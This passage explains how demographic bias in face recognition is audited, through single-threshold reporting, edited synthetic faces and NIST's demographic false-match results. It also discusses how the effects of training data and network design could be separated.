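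ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for reporting demographic differences in biometric systems, calls for error rates by group. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), it does not prescribe a single fairness score. Linghu and colleagues point out that the standard recommends one threshold for everyone. They discourage the older practice of choosing the best threshold for each group, because it makes systems look fairer than they are. A passport gate, for example, can't normally change its threshold for each person.

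Two groups can have the same average similarity score but very different numbers of the highly similar pairs that cause false matches. Existing measures often miss such differences, so Solano, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions*, propose a measure that gives extreme scores more weight.

### Changing one thing in the picture

Groups differ in many ways at once, such as skin tone, hairstyle, age, lighting and camera. An auditor can test one difference at a time by editing photographs to change only that feature. Suppose a gender classifier is 8 points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women. The auditor darkens the skin in 1,000 portraits of lighter-skinned women and changes nothing else. If 25 correct answers become wrong and 15 wrong answers become correct, accuracy falls by 1 point, with a margin of error of 1.2 points.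 Skin tone by itself would then explain little of the gap, and the auditor would next test hair, facial shape or lighting.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, ran tests of this kind by generating series of matched faces that differed in chosen attributes and asking people to judge them. Errors in gender classifiers appeared to stem from gender and skin colour in a conventional analysis of real photographs, but from gender, hair length, age and facial hair in the tests with synthetic faces. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to face recognition and found that three research models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces.

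The method depends on the edit changing only what the auditor intended. A generator trained mostly on pictures of long-haired women wearing make-up may add make-up whenever it lengthens the hair. An edit that darkens the skin can look like dimmer lighting. If the generator was trained mainly on white faces, as StyleGAN was, it may also draw darker faces less realistically, and its flaws would then cause some of the classifier's errors. Asking people to rate every attribute of the edited faces, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, catches some of these problems but misses traces of editing that only a network can detect.

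The correct answer can also be unclear. In a series of faces that gradually changes from male to female, people will disagree about where the label should change, so a classifier's label for a face near the middle can't be clearly wrong.

Edited images show which features of a picture a network responds to, but not why it learned to respond to them. If short hair makes a classifier mislabel women, the training data may have contained few short-haired women, or the design may make the network more likely to rely on hair. To find out, the auditor could train P and Q on the same data and then test both on the same edited pictures. If only P's answers changed with hair length, the design would be at least part of the reason.

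### Auditing from outside

Most of these steps require retraining the network, which outside auditors can rarely do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest outside audit of face recognition. Companies submit finished programs, and NIST measures the programs' errors on its own collections of photographs.

To measure false matches, NIST compares good-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each program's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 of these comparisons produce a false match overall, but the rates for particular groups can be very different. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives the rates for one program from Innovatrics, the company behind the one-kilobyte face images. The program falsely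 matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate about 220 times as high.

Other programs have similar gaps. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analysed NIST's results from March 2025. Among the ten most accurate programs, the false match rate was on average about 23 times as high for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the differences persisted in the latest results.

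Poor photography is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between groups in NIST's test, since they appear with well-lit frontal portraits. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the broad patterns either, because NIST uses more than a billion pairs of photos. Rates for narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, are less certain, and the ratio of two such rates is even less certain.

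Errors in the records could also inflate the ratios. If one person appears under two names, a correct match counts as a false one, and some countries' records may contain more of these errors. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company finds a difference of about 1.5 times between racial groups. That is far below NIST's figures, but it comes from a developer and is not supported by published data.

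The test cannot show whether data or design caused the gap, because NIST receives the programs already trained and can't vary either one. NIST gives one plausible reason of each kind: developers do not train their programs on diverse enough data, and they do not use a loss function designed to equalise false positive rates.

We can learn a little more by comparing versions of a program over time. The Federation looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions. For Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, the ratios between regions, sexes and age groups all tended to fall over time, while SenseTime's rose. The test method stayed the same, so the developers must have changed something that affects the gap. But they may have changed the training data, layers and loss all at once, in which case the comparison can't separate their effects.

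The same report cites an older finding that Western programs did better on white faces and East Asian programs did better on East Asian ones, and gives differences in training data as the likely reason. That is probably right, since there is little reason for network layers to differ so neatly by region. But the finding doesn't rule out that developers also tuned their designs on local faces.

How much more an auditor could learn depends on the access a company allows. With only the finished program, the auditor can compress or edit the input photographs and measure the effect on each group. A description of the training data would show whether a group was rare, but would not prove that the rarity caused the gap. The Federation suggests that governments could encourage companies to publish such descriptions, for example through purchasing rules. With the weights, the auditor could test pruning,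 quantization or a new last layer, but everything the network had already learned would stay in place.

Only retraining can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design. The company could retrain the classifier on its own computers, following the auditor's plan, so that it would not have to share anyone's photographs. A minimal experiment would train two architectures on two versions of the training data, the original and a rebalanced one. With ten random seeds for each combination, that makes 40 training runs, which may be too expensive for the largest networks.

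NIST's existing test is an easier option because companies already submit several versions of their programs. A company could submit one pair of versions that differ only in their training data and another pair that differ only in their layers. NIST could then measure how much each change affects the accuracy gap between groups without seeing any training photographs.
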